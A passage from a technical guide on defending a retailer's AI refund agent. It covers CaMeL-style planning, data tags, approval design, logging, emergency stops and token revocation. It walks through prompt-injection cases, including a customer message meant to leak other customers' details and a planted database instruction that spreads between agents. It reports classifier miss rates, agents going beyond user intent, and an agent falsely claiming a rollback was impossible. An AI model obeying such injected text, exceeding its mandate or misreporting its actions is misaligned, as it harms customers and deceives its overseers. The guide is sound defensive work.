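CaMeL normally trusts the user and distrusts the emails and web pages that the agent reads. The refund agent's user is the customer, so the retailer has to draw the line elsewhere. The planner can receive the retailer's instructions and the order that the customer selected on the website, while the message goes only to the quarantined model. A simplified plan might be:

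```
order   = read_order(ticket.order)
damaged = quarantined("Is it damaged? yes/no", ticket.message)
similar = search_tickets(order.item)

if damaged == "yes":
    refund(order, order.item, order.price)

reply = quarantined("Draft a reply",
                    ticket.message, order, similar)
send_email(ticket.customer, reply)
```

The man's sentence reaches the quarantined model twice and may well mislead it. But that model can only fill in the variables "damaged" and "reply", so it can't add another search or a second email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only the paths that trusted information set in advance. The fixed plan limits the man to the details of ten customers, whereas an ordinary agent that obeyed him could have searched 50 times and collected the details of 500.

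Untrusted text can still affect which path in the plan the agent takes. If the customer lies about the crack, "damaged" becomes "yes" and the agent proposes a refund. Zhou and Zhang warn that restricting a source to a yes-or-no answer doesn't give it the authority to decide the question. The retailer may accept a customer's word that a kettle is cracked, but not that a manager has approved an exception.

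### Tags that follow the data

The fixed plan doesn't remove the ten addresses, because it gives the quarantined model the message and the old tickets together. CaMeL deals with them through its tags, which record where each value came from and who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps the restrictions of both. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules:

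permitted readers (result) = permitted readers (a) ∩ permitted readers (b)

allow an email only if: recipients ⊆ permitted readers (text)

Only the man and the support staff may read his order, and only the support staff and the customer who wrote an old ticket may read that ticket. Assuming ten different customers wrote the tickets, only the support staff may read both the order and all the tickets, so the interpreter blocks the reply to him. This is the layer that stops the email, and it works however persuasive his message was because no language model takes part in the decision.

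Another tag records whether the agent can trust a value, and anything derived even partly from untrusted text counts as untrusted. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps the untrusted tag. A policy can then block anything from being sent to that address. The retailer could apply the same rule to new bank account numbers, but couldn't apply it strictly to refunds, because each of the 300 a day depends on something a customer wrote.

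The rule on permitted readers can also block harmless messages, because a text's tags depend on the inputs used to write it, not on what it says. The interpreter would block the words "Sorry about your kettle" from being sent to an honest customer, because the quarantined model had the old tickets as input when it drafted the reply. Kim and colleagues call this label creep, and say it can make an agent unusable unless somebody writes safe rules for relaxing the tags.

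The retailer can solve this by having the search return only the type of fault and how the support worker resolved it from each old ticket. It needs only these two fields, both chosen from fixed lists, and can tag them as readable by customers. The replies then go out, and the quarantined model has no stranger's address to include. Deleting names from the full text of old tickets would be less reliable, because the program that deletes them is another filter.

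### Gaps in the guarantee

A refusal can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of an agent with private notes. The tags prevent the agent from sending the notes, but an attacker who can see a refused request's arguments may learn something from them. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in that model. The retailer should therefore tell the man only that a support worker will reply, and keep the full request in an internal log.

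The interpreter may also lose track of a dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that a variable can keep a trusted tag even when an untrusted condition has determined its value. This software flaw can be fixed, but until it is, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily require something to happen later, such as a confirmation email after every refund. But the plan is a program, so other software can check it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker and tested it on seven deliberately faulty plans for a security team, including one that isolated a computer without approval. It caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose faults that CaMeL's policies weren't designed to express, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

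A larger gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and told the first to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent's planner never received that instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so its planner added a step to email the data.

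Their remedy divides each message between agents into an instruction, which can't contain anything that came from a tool, and a set of variables, which the receiving planner can't read. When the refund agent consults the photo agent, the instruction should be a fixed sentence such as "Assess whether this item is damaged", and the customer's description should be a variable.

### The cost in completed tasks

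A planner that fixes its plan before seeing any results will fail at some tasks that an ordinary agent completes. Kolluri and colleagues put this loss in task completion at up to 30 percent for CaMeL and similar systems from 2025 on AgentDojo's simulated tasks.

The loss seems to be smaller with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with several agents sharing each task. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Dividing the messages between agents lowered completion for those two models by less than one further point. The researchers set no policies on data, so these losses come mostly from planning in advance. The retailer's rule on permitted readers could increase them.

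Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attack cases on each model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.5 percent with it. With Claude Fable 5, the rate fell from 1.5 percent to zero. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, but they advise against concluding that newer models no longer need it, because the attacks may have been too weak. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks when no attack was present, perhaps because the test resembles an attack, so some of its resistance may be general reluctance.

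Policies on data can also block harmless requests. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, again without attacks. It completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and the policies refused most of the remaining 26. They report no figure for the same model without CaMeL, so the test doesn't directly show how much the policies reduced task completion.

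How much a policy limits an agent's ability to do ordinary tasks depends heavily on how the policy is written. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two sets of rules on AgentDojo under the same enforcement software. One set came from FIDES, a system that passes labels along with all the information an agent handles, and the other checked the origin of data. Attacks succeeded 0.6 percent of the time under the FIDES rules and 0.9 percent under the origin rules, compared with 14.1 percent without either. But the agent completed only 33.2 percent of ordinary tasks under the FIDES rules, compared with 62.5 percent under the origin rules. If a company finds its agent unusable, it is worth rewriting the rules before abandoning them.

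*INFUSE* (2026) reports the least encouraging result, which concerns agents that run commands directly on a computer. The researchers adapted CaMeL's central idea and Progent into gates on those commands and tested both on five models. In nine of ten comparisons, attacks succeeded at a rate indistinguishable from that for an undefended agent. Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with usable data, although in its creators' own tests it had barely reduced them. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations. A single command can read, change and send files, so commands are probably harder to check than calls to a refund tool with three fields.

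Kolluri and colleagues argue that many comparisons are unfair to structural defences because they credit the undefended agent with every task it finishes, although a real product would often stop and ask a person before an important step. In their test with OpenAI's o3-mini, which counted only tasks that needed no human approval, an ordinary agent completed 24.3 percent and one with FIDES completed 50.1 percent. This is a fair point for companies that would otherwise approve every important action by hand, but it is less relevant to the retailer, whose agent issues most refunds without asking anyone.

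### Workspaces, network destinations and secrets

A sandbox is an isolated workspace that gives a program its own files, memory and processes and cuts it off from the rest of the machine. The retailer can create a new sandbox for each ticket and delete it afterwards, so the man's sentence can't stay in the agent's memory and affect the next customer. The photo agent also needs a sandbox, because it opens files that strangers upload.

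*APPA* (2026) proposes creating isolated branches only when the system needs them, rather than permanently separating two models. A branch confines the untrusted text but doesn't reverse actions that take effect outside it, such as an email the agent sends from inside the branch.

Limiting network destinations covers routes that don't go through the agent's tools. The refund agent's workspace needs to reach only the gateway and the model provider, so a firewall can block everything else. This matters even if the agent never deliberately uploads anything. Kim and colleagues point out that a web address in the agent's output can contain private data, and that software that opens the address automatically passes the data to whoever runs the site. An agent that researches products on the open web needs to reach far more destinations, so the limit protects it less.

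The strongest protection is to keep private data away from the model. The retailer already does this with credentials. *AOHP* (2026), a design for agents built into an operating system, does the same for personal data. It replaces private text with a labelled reference before the agent sees it, and a trusted component handles the real value. The refund agent could then write "We will collect the kettle from [delivery address]" without receiving the address. This works for values that the model only passes on, but it wouldn't work for the customer's description of the crack, because the model has to assess it.

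### The man's email with one layer missing

The table returns to the original search, which supplies names and addresses, and removes one layer at a time.

| Layer | Effect on the email | If only this layer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | May send the ticket to a support worker first | Every such message reaches the agent |
| Fixed plan | Allows one search and one email | The agent may repeat the search and attempt other actions |
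| Tags for permitted readers | Refuse the email | The email leaves unless a filter catches it |
| Output filter | Holds the email if it recognises the addresses | The tags still refuse the email |
| New workspace for each ticket | None | The man's sentence may influence later tickets |
| List of network destinations | None, because the email leaves through the retailer's own mail service | Other software in the workspace could send data elsewhere |

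The tags make the biggest difference. Without them, if the output filter misses the addresses, the man receives the email within seconds. The log records a permitted message to a verified customer, and the retailer can't recall the email. Limiting the search to two harmless fields would have prevented this even without tags and is much less work than rebuilding the agent around CaMeL, so the retailer should make that change first.

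### Where filters and firmer limits belong

Filters are cheap to add because a company can put them around an agent it already has. They also catch accidental errors, such as a reply containing the wrong customer's address. Some attacks will get past them, so they are best suited to sorting incoming tickets and checking outgoing text, or to serving as the main defence where a failure does little harm. An action that could cause serious and irreversible harm in one step, such as sending personal data or changing a bank account, needs a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

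Such limits are still uncommon. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that tracked the flow of data, though the products may have changed since. One reason may be the preparation they require. With CaMeL, for instance, someone must describe the exact format of every tool's results, because the planner writes code to handle them before it has seen any.

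The loss of flexibility depends on whether anyone can plan the task before reading the untrusted text. Refund tickets follow a few patterns, so a fixed plan should suit most of them, and a support worker can handle the rest. Planning ahead is harder for an office assistant told to complete the ten tasks in an email from Alice, because the plan depends on the email's contents. FIDES lets the planner open the email but then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted, so each important action may need approval. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, can instead ask the user once whether to trust the email, but the user then has to notice if one of the ten tasks didn't come from Alice.

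## Choosing which actions a person must approve

Prudentia's question about Alice's email is an example of human approval, in which a named person must accept or refuse a proposed action before it runs. Most of the controls above leave some decisions to a person. The gateway holds large refunds for the duty manager, and Progent requests approval before an agent gains a new tool. A person can use knowledge that isn't recorded in any database, but can read only a limited number of requests a day, so the retailer has to choose which actions a manager must approve.

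### Forbid, approve or allow

It is easiest to start with the actions the agent must never take. The retailer's gateway refuses any call to delete an order or change the bank account that receives a refund, and nobody can override it. A person must approve any remaining action that could do serious harm and is hard to reverse, such as a refund that takes a customer's 30-day total above $200. The agent does everything else without approval, including small refunds and changes of delivery address before dispatch, and the gateway logs these actions.

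Sent emails can't be recalled, which is a reason to require approval, but the agent sends about 1,000 a day, and checking each for three minutes would take 50 hours. The retailer therefore has to rely on rules about the recipient and the contents, and hold for approval only the emails that its output filter flags.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

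People tend to choose approval even where forbidding an action would serve them better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people set rules for an assistant that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private data during a simulated day. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. No task required private data, so "never" would have blocked every unwanted look at it without blocking any task, but only ten people chose it. They didn't know which tasks were coming, so "ask" probably seemed prudent. But it only postponed the decision, and when unwanted actions came up as requests, they approved two-thirds of them.

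### What an approval request should contain

A request can look harmless because the reason to refuse it lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Because of a planted instruction, the agent saves the individual invoice entries, not just the totals, in a file called report.csv. Its next request is for permission to send this file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, and the request does not show what the file contains.

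The researchers tested four designs of approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
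| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the combined effect brought a further gain, but with groups this small it could be due to chance, and the researchers were testing their own design. The last design is still sensible to copy, because reviewers who used it were also slightly faster than those who had to work through the log.

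For a refund on a coffee machine, the duty manager might see this:

```
REFUND $230 to customer-4821
Item:      coffee machine, order 7902, price paid $230
Effect:    her refunds in 30 days rise from $40 to $270
           money leaves today and is hard to recover
Held by:   30-day total above $200
Evidence:  conversation, photograph, payment record
Expires:   16:00

[Approve this refund]   [Refuse]
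```

The gateway fills in these lines from the order and payment records. If the agent wrote them, a misreading that led to a bad refund could also lead the agent to describe that refund convincingly.

The request has to reach someone with authority over what the action affects. If Andrew Bird's agent had asked him before it cancelled a stranger's place in the pilates class, his consent would not have made the cancellation legitimate, because the place wasn't his to give up. The retailer's gateway therefore checks that the approver is the duty manager on shift, and it sends the request to someone else if she is also the customer.

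If nobody answers by 16:00, the request lapses and the ticket goes to a support worker. If silence counted as consent, refunds that nobody had time to read would be paid. Each approval is valid once, and only for this order, item and amount. If the agent then proposes $240, or tries to refund a second coffee machine, the gateway requests a new approval. Hossain and colleagues point to research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the person approved.

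### Approval on a separate device

If the approval button appears in the agent's own window, software that has taken over the window may be able to press it. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a finished standard from the OpenID Foundation, moves the decision to another device. One of its original uses was in call centres, where a bank employee can ask a caller to confirm her identity on her phone. For the coffee machine it would work as follows:

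1. The gateway sends the login server a request that names the duty manager, with a short message and an expiry time.
2. The login server returns a reference number and sends a notification to her phone.
3. She reads the request and confirms it with her fingerprint, or refuses.
4. The gateway checks back with the reference number. It receives a token if she approved, and an error if she refused or the time ran out.

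The agent can't approve its own request this way, and the retailer gets good evidence that the duty manager's phone was involved. However, CIBA's message is meant to be short, and "Approve refund?" would give her almost no information. The retailer can add the order, item and amount with Rich Authorization Requests, but the app on her phone has to display them. CIBA also allows for a code that only the user knows, and the login server won't send a notification without it. The code helps against strangers who trigger unwanted requests, but not against an agent that legitimately asks too often.

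### What repeated requests do to people

NIST compares an agent that constantly needs permission to an attack called MFA bombing, in which someone with a stolen password triggers login prompts until the victim taps "approve" without thinking. Such an agent can teach people the same reflex with no attacker involved. NIST adds that thoughtless approvals undermine the accountability that approval is meant to provide. If a duty manager approves a fraudulent refund without reading it, the log will still record her as the person who accepted it.

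The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's measurements of its own coding agent, Claude Code, which in manual mode asks users before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Neither post gives the number of requests behind its figure. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would accept 99 percent of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

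The August post describes a more informative experiment, in which a research company had 1,053 paid software testers work on a coding task. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of an approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

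The testers were working in someone else's project and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to support a product that replaces these approvals. But the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, likewise found that time and fatigue affect how closely people monitor an agent. It also reports that practitioners care whether an action can be undone.

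Approval requests can annoy people enough that they turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### Independent studies

Researchers outside the large AI companies have found higher detection rates, though still not reassuring ones. In another group in Yan's study, 34 people without a software background had to approve or refuse each of the 18 actions in the simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, and participants approved these 40.3 percent of the time. Approval varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Participants seem to have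 decided based on whether an action looked helpful or harmful.

For a third group in the same study, a language model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant for approval. It referred all seven unwanted actions, and the participants approved 46.1 percent of them. So even a filter that catches every unwanted action can lose much of its value if people then approve those actions.

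Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured whether people noticed that an attacker had manipulated their agent's work. With only a warning at the start, 8.6 percent noticed something wrong, compared with 20.0 percent with a constant reminder beside each answer and 25.0 percent with an alert that interrupted the task. The paper reports inconsistent group sizes, so the exact rates are uncertain, but even the highest is low.

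The studies suggest that people catch fewer bad actions when bad actions are rare, though their rates aren't directly comparable because they used different tasks and different people. In Hossain and colleagues' test, half of the requests were harmful, and reviewers with the plainest design refused 45 percent of the harmful ones. In Anthropic's experiment, each session included one dangerous command, and testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. Most approvers at work face conditions closer to those in Anthropic's experiment.

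### Approving a plan in advance

An agent can ask for approval less often if a person approves its whole plan before it starts. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a possible remedy for consent fatigue. Suppose a supplier recalls a $230 coffee machine that 40 of the retailer's customers bought. Approving the refunds one at a time would take two hours. Instead, the agent prepares a list of the 40 orders, with a $230 refund for each and a Friday deadline for payment. The duty manager spends 15 minutes comparing the list with the supplier's serial numbers. The gateway then allows those 40 refunds and requires a new approval for any others.

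Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of single requests, according to Anthropic. This suggests that they read plans more critically. It doesn't show that they catch more harmful steps, since users may have rejected many of the plans only because they preferred another approach.

A plan also needs limits that a program can enforce. If the duty manager approved "refund everyone affected by the recall", she would have approved refunds for whoever the agent decided was affected. Reviewers can also miss a problem in a long plan when it depends on several steps together. In Hossain and colleagues' test, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests of that kind, whether they had the full log or the statement of the combined effect.

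### Letting a classifier decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approvals with a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in this mode by default on every plan. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither those explanations nor text planted in the results can influence it directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again.

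Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees (the false-positive rate). It wrongly allowed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted (the false-negative rates). The 17 percent figure represents only nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

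In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and let through six that they had refused. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the risky actions. Many of these were changes to files, which can bypass the classifier. The scenarios were harder than ordinary work, so 81 percent isn't the miss rate to expect in practice, but the experiment's 11 percent may be too low when it is unclear what the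 user agreed to.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may do riskier work.

A similar classifier would suit the retailer less well because it checks the user's messages for consent, and a customer making a fraudulent refund claim would consent to the refund. The retailer shouldn't let such a classifier approve large payments. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

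### Fifteen hours or 45 minutes

If checking a refund takes three minutes, approving all 300 daily refunds takes 15 hours, which is full-time work for two people. Approving only the 15 above $200 takes 45 minutes and covers over a fifth of the money. Checking customers whose smaller refunds add up to more than $200 in 30 days adds a little time.

The threshold does not catch the 14 mistaken refunds of $40 each. Approvers who reviewed every refund would stop about two of the 14 if they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, or about eight if they did as well as Yan's participants. The retailer would save between $80 and $330 a day for nearly 16 hours of work, or $5 to $21 an hour. Even $21 an hour would barely cover the approvers' wages.

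The limits catch only some patterns of small wrong refunds. The 30-day total holds for approval the sixth claim of a customer who repeatedly asks for $40, and the hourly limit and daily cap stop a runaway agent. But the 14 wrong refunds go to different customers and bring the day's small refunds to $11,960, well below the $15,000 cap. No limit on money would catch them without also holding many proper refunds.

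The website's refund-request button would work better if the gateway held refunds that lack a button press for a person to check, instead of refusing them. If 12 of the 14 mistakes lack a button press, and ten customers who want a refund forget to press it, a support worker would have 22 cases a day to check, which takes 66 minutes. More than half of those cases would be wrong, compared with fewer than one in 20 in a queue of all 314 refunds, so the worker would have good reason to read each one.

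### Mandatory approval and false assurance

The argument for mandatory approval is strongest where one action can cause serious and permanent harm. Spending three minutes on each request is worthwhile if the reviewer stops even half of the bad $2,000 refunds. Mandatory approval also forces the retailer to name someone who can refuse a request, and some laws require human oversight regardless of its measured benefit.

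The argument against requiring human approval is that it can make people feel safer than they are. Yan's participants reported a similarly high sense of control in all three groups, although those who wrote their own rules let through the most unwanted actions. A manager who believes that a person checks every refund may see no need for a daily cap. If a refund then goes wrong, people may be tempted to blame the duty manager who approved it as her 200th request of the day, rather than whoever sent her that many.

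This objection applies much more to routine approval than to approval of rare, serious actions. The retailer should keep the duty manager's 15 decisions a day and set its other limits on the assumption that she will miss some bad refunds. To find out how many she misses, the support manager can add a few invented requests to her queue each week, such as a refund for an item the customer never bought, with the gateway set to pay none of them. If she approves most of these, the retailer should send her fewer or clearer requests and shouldn't count her approval as protection until her results improve.

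## Recording, stopping and undoing what an agent does

The duty manager will approve some bad refunds, and the agent will issue others that nobody reviews. The retailer then has to find out what happened, stop the agent and repair what it can. All three require good records, which the retailer has to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

### One entry for one refund

Investigators can't reliably find the cause of a mistake by running the agent again. As the Australian Signals Directorate points out, an agent may act differently even when the prompt looks identical. The record of the $230 refund for the coffee machine might look like this:

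```
action:     A-58213             ticket: T-90417
user:       customer-4821, signed in at 14:20
agent:      refund-agent, copy 07, model of 18 September
authority:  retailer -> refund-agent, grant 7
sub-agent:  refund-agent -> photo-agent, photograph 3
call:       refund(order 7902, coffee machine, $230)
decision:   14:31:05  HOLD, 30-day total above $200, rules v12
approver:   14:44:52  H. Lindqvist, duty manager
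recheck:    14:44:53  ALLOW, rules v12
result:     14:44:55  paid, payment P-33107
```

The two lines on authority and the sub-agent record the delegation chain. If the coffee machine turns out to be intact, an investigator can follow them to the photo agent's assessment. The entry includes the version of the rules because someone may have changed the $200 threshold since then. The result comes from the payments service because an agent's own account can be false. Replit's agent, for example, falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible.

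The gateway assigns the call the number A-58213 before evaluating it, and every system that handles the refund records that number in its log. Without the number, an investigator would have to match entries by time and amount, which won't work when 20 copies of the agent are issuing $40 refunds on the same evening.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. In the retailer's case, the gateway and the payments service send entries to a separate log server under their own accounts. Comparing the two logs also shows when the agent has bypassed the gateway, because the payments service will have recorded a refund from the agent that the gateway didn't.

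### Why existing logs confuse the agent with its user

South reports that logs often record an agent's call the same way as an action by the user. Many logs have a single field for whoever made the request, which was enough when people made every request themselves.

Even with a token that names both parties, each system has to log both the "sub" and "act" fields, along with the ticket number. If the order system logs only "sub", and not the "act" field that names the agent, the customer will appear to have looked up her own order. Refund tokens name refund-agent in "sub", so logging only that field would leave out the customer.

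### What it costs to keep the prompts

The sample entry records what the agent did but not why. To find out why, an investigator needs the model's input and output, which take up much more space. Suppose each input averages 30 kilobytes, 20 of which are standing instructions and tool descriptions. If every ticket runs the model three times, as the kettle refund did, the retailer will store about 90 megabytes of input a day, two-thirds of which is the same text repeated 3,000 times. The retailer can instead store each version of that text once and refer to it. Storage is cheap at this scale, though an agent that writes code for hours produces far more data. The Australian Signals Directorate is also concerned that meaningful information is hard to find in such repetitive logs.

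Privacy is the more serious problem for the retailer. Customers mention illnesses and deaths in the family, and a complete log is a second copy of everything they wrote. South describes a wider conflict, in which the traceability that auditors need also makes it possible to track a person's agent across services and profile that person. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove that it has permission without revealing its identity, but they are still difficult to fit into existing identity standards.

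A reasonable compromise is to keep the short entries for several years and the conversations for 90 days, with the conversations in a separate store that records who opens them. After 90 days, the retailer could still prove who approved a refund, but probably not why the agent proposed it.

### An emergency stop, in order

Suppose a new version of the model goes live at noon. At two o'clock, the support worker reading the daily sample finds several refunds to customers who had only asked a question, and someone with the authority orders a stop.

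1. Halt new tool calls. An administrator puts a rule at the top of the gateway's list that refuses every call from refund-agent. It applies from the next call and doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction to stop. New tickets go to support workers.
2. Revoke the credentials. The login server stops issuing tokens to the agent and cancels existing ones, including the photo agent's narrower tokens. This protects any system that the agent, or a thief with its token, can reach without going through the gateway.
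3. Cancel sub-agents and queued work. This includes refunds that are waiting for the duty manager. Otherwise she could approve one at three o'clock and release a payment that the faulty agent proposed.
4. Check what has already happened. The retailer uses the log to list every action since noon, and asks the payments service about any request without a recorded result.

A false alarm would do little harm, since 12 or 13 refunds an hour would wait for a support worker. The retailer can therefore stop the agent on a suspicion. Stopping an agent that updates servers needs more care, because interrupting an update could do more damage than letting it finish.

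### Work that outlives the stop

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. All three signs are genuine, but a remote worker can still act on a message the agent had already placed in a queue.

Zhu and Wang propose numbering each period of authority and having the receiving service check the number, which they call a fence. The retailer's agent works under grant 7. After the stop, the retailer retires that grant, and the payments service refuses any request that depends on it, however long the request has been waiting. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action the agent had already scheduled still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that retired the authority without a fence.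 It failed in the two runs that retired the authority and used a fence. The tests were small and used no real outside services, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how often such late actions occur.

A sub-agent may also work for someone else. If the photo agent also assesses pictures for the warehouse, shutting it down would stop legitimate work. *VERA* (2026) proposes that a revocation name the one delegation that is ending, so that an agent with another valid source of authority stays active. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must explicitly switch its remaining work to that source. Otherwise, leftover jobs from the faulty refund agent could continue under the warehouse's name.

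Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a credential also doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. If the connection dropped during a refund at 13:59, the stop prevents another attempt, but it's still unclear whether the first one went through, so the $40 stays reserved as it would after any other timeout. Zhu and Wang similarly use three verdicts, "stopped", "not stopped" and "unknown", and never treat a lack of response as proof that the agent has stopped.

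### Why a revoked token can keep working

A service usually checks an access token by verifying its signature and expiry time. This is quick and doesn't require contacting the login server, but it doesn't detect whether that server has revoked the token. Checking with the login server on every request would detect this, but would delay each request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that if a service instead checks every parent token in a delegation chain, the delay grows with the length of the chain.

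Shorter token lifetimes reduce the lag, but Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that when the company tried them, they made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without removing the risk. Microsoft's tokens last one hour by default.

The alternative is for the login server to notify the services. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems send each other security events. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the events themselves, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in risk level. They intend them for "human or robotic users", so the events can apply to agents. A simplified message to the order system would be:

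```
{
  "iss":    "retailer-login",
  "aud":    "order-system",
  "sub_id": "refund-agent",
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": "14:03:08",
      "reason_admin":    "Wrong refunds since noon"
    }
  }
}
```

The order system verifies the login server's signature, records the revocation and then refuses the agent's tokens, even if they have not expired. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both specifications as final in September 2025. A companion profile, meant to help different companies' products work together, was still under revision a year later, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

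Microsoft has offered its version since January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Events usually take effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Because services no longer rely on expiry, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good, and they would be harmful if an event failed to arrive.

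The table assumes that the agent continues at its usual rate of about 12 refunds an hour, that each is for $40, and that all of them are wrong.

| What ends the agent's access | Longest delay | Further wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-minute token expires | 60 minutes | $480 |
| A 5-minute token expires | 5 minutes | $40 |
| An event cancels a 28-hour token | 15 minutes | $120 |
| The event is lost, and a 28-hour token expires | 28 hours | $13,440 |
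| The gateway refuses all the agent's calls | None for new calls | $0 |

As with a stolen token, a runaway agent could issue all 40 refunds allowed in an hour before even a five-minute token expired.

A company also can't assume that continuous access evaluation covers its agents. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature supports programs only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's main interface for its business data. The developer has to opt in, and the feature excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft handles. Even for employees, removing an account from a group may not take effect for up to a day, so in an emergency it's better to revoke the session directly.

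### Delivered but not enforced

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation is received but not passed on. A login server sent the revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers confirmed that they had the revocation, but 112 of 225 later calls still went through and changed files or database records, in every one of 30 rounds. No later calls went through when the link was working.

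The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four disconnected gateways, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often revocation fails. The important result is that the login server registered a successful delivery each time. In another test, an agent that chose its own next steps made 344 calls after such a partial revocation, and 145 of them had effects.

Liu and colleagues would therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it refuses the agent and a separate check of the files and records finds no new effects. The retailer can do the second check by watching the payments log for refunds after 14:03.

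### Ways to undo an action

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. The retailer should restore the previous model before it restarts the agent, but this will not reverse the refunds made since noon. There are four main ways to deal with those refunds.

| Method | What it can restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
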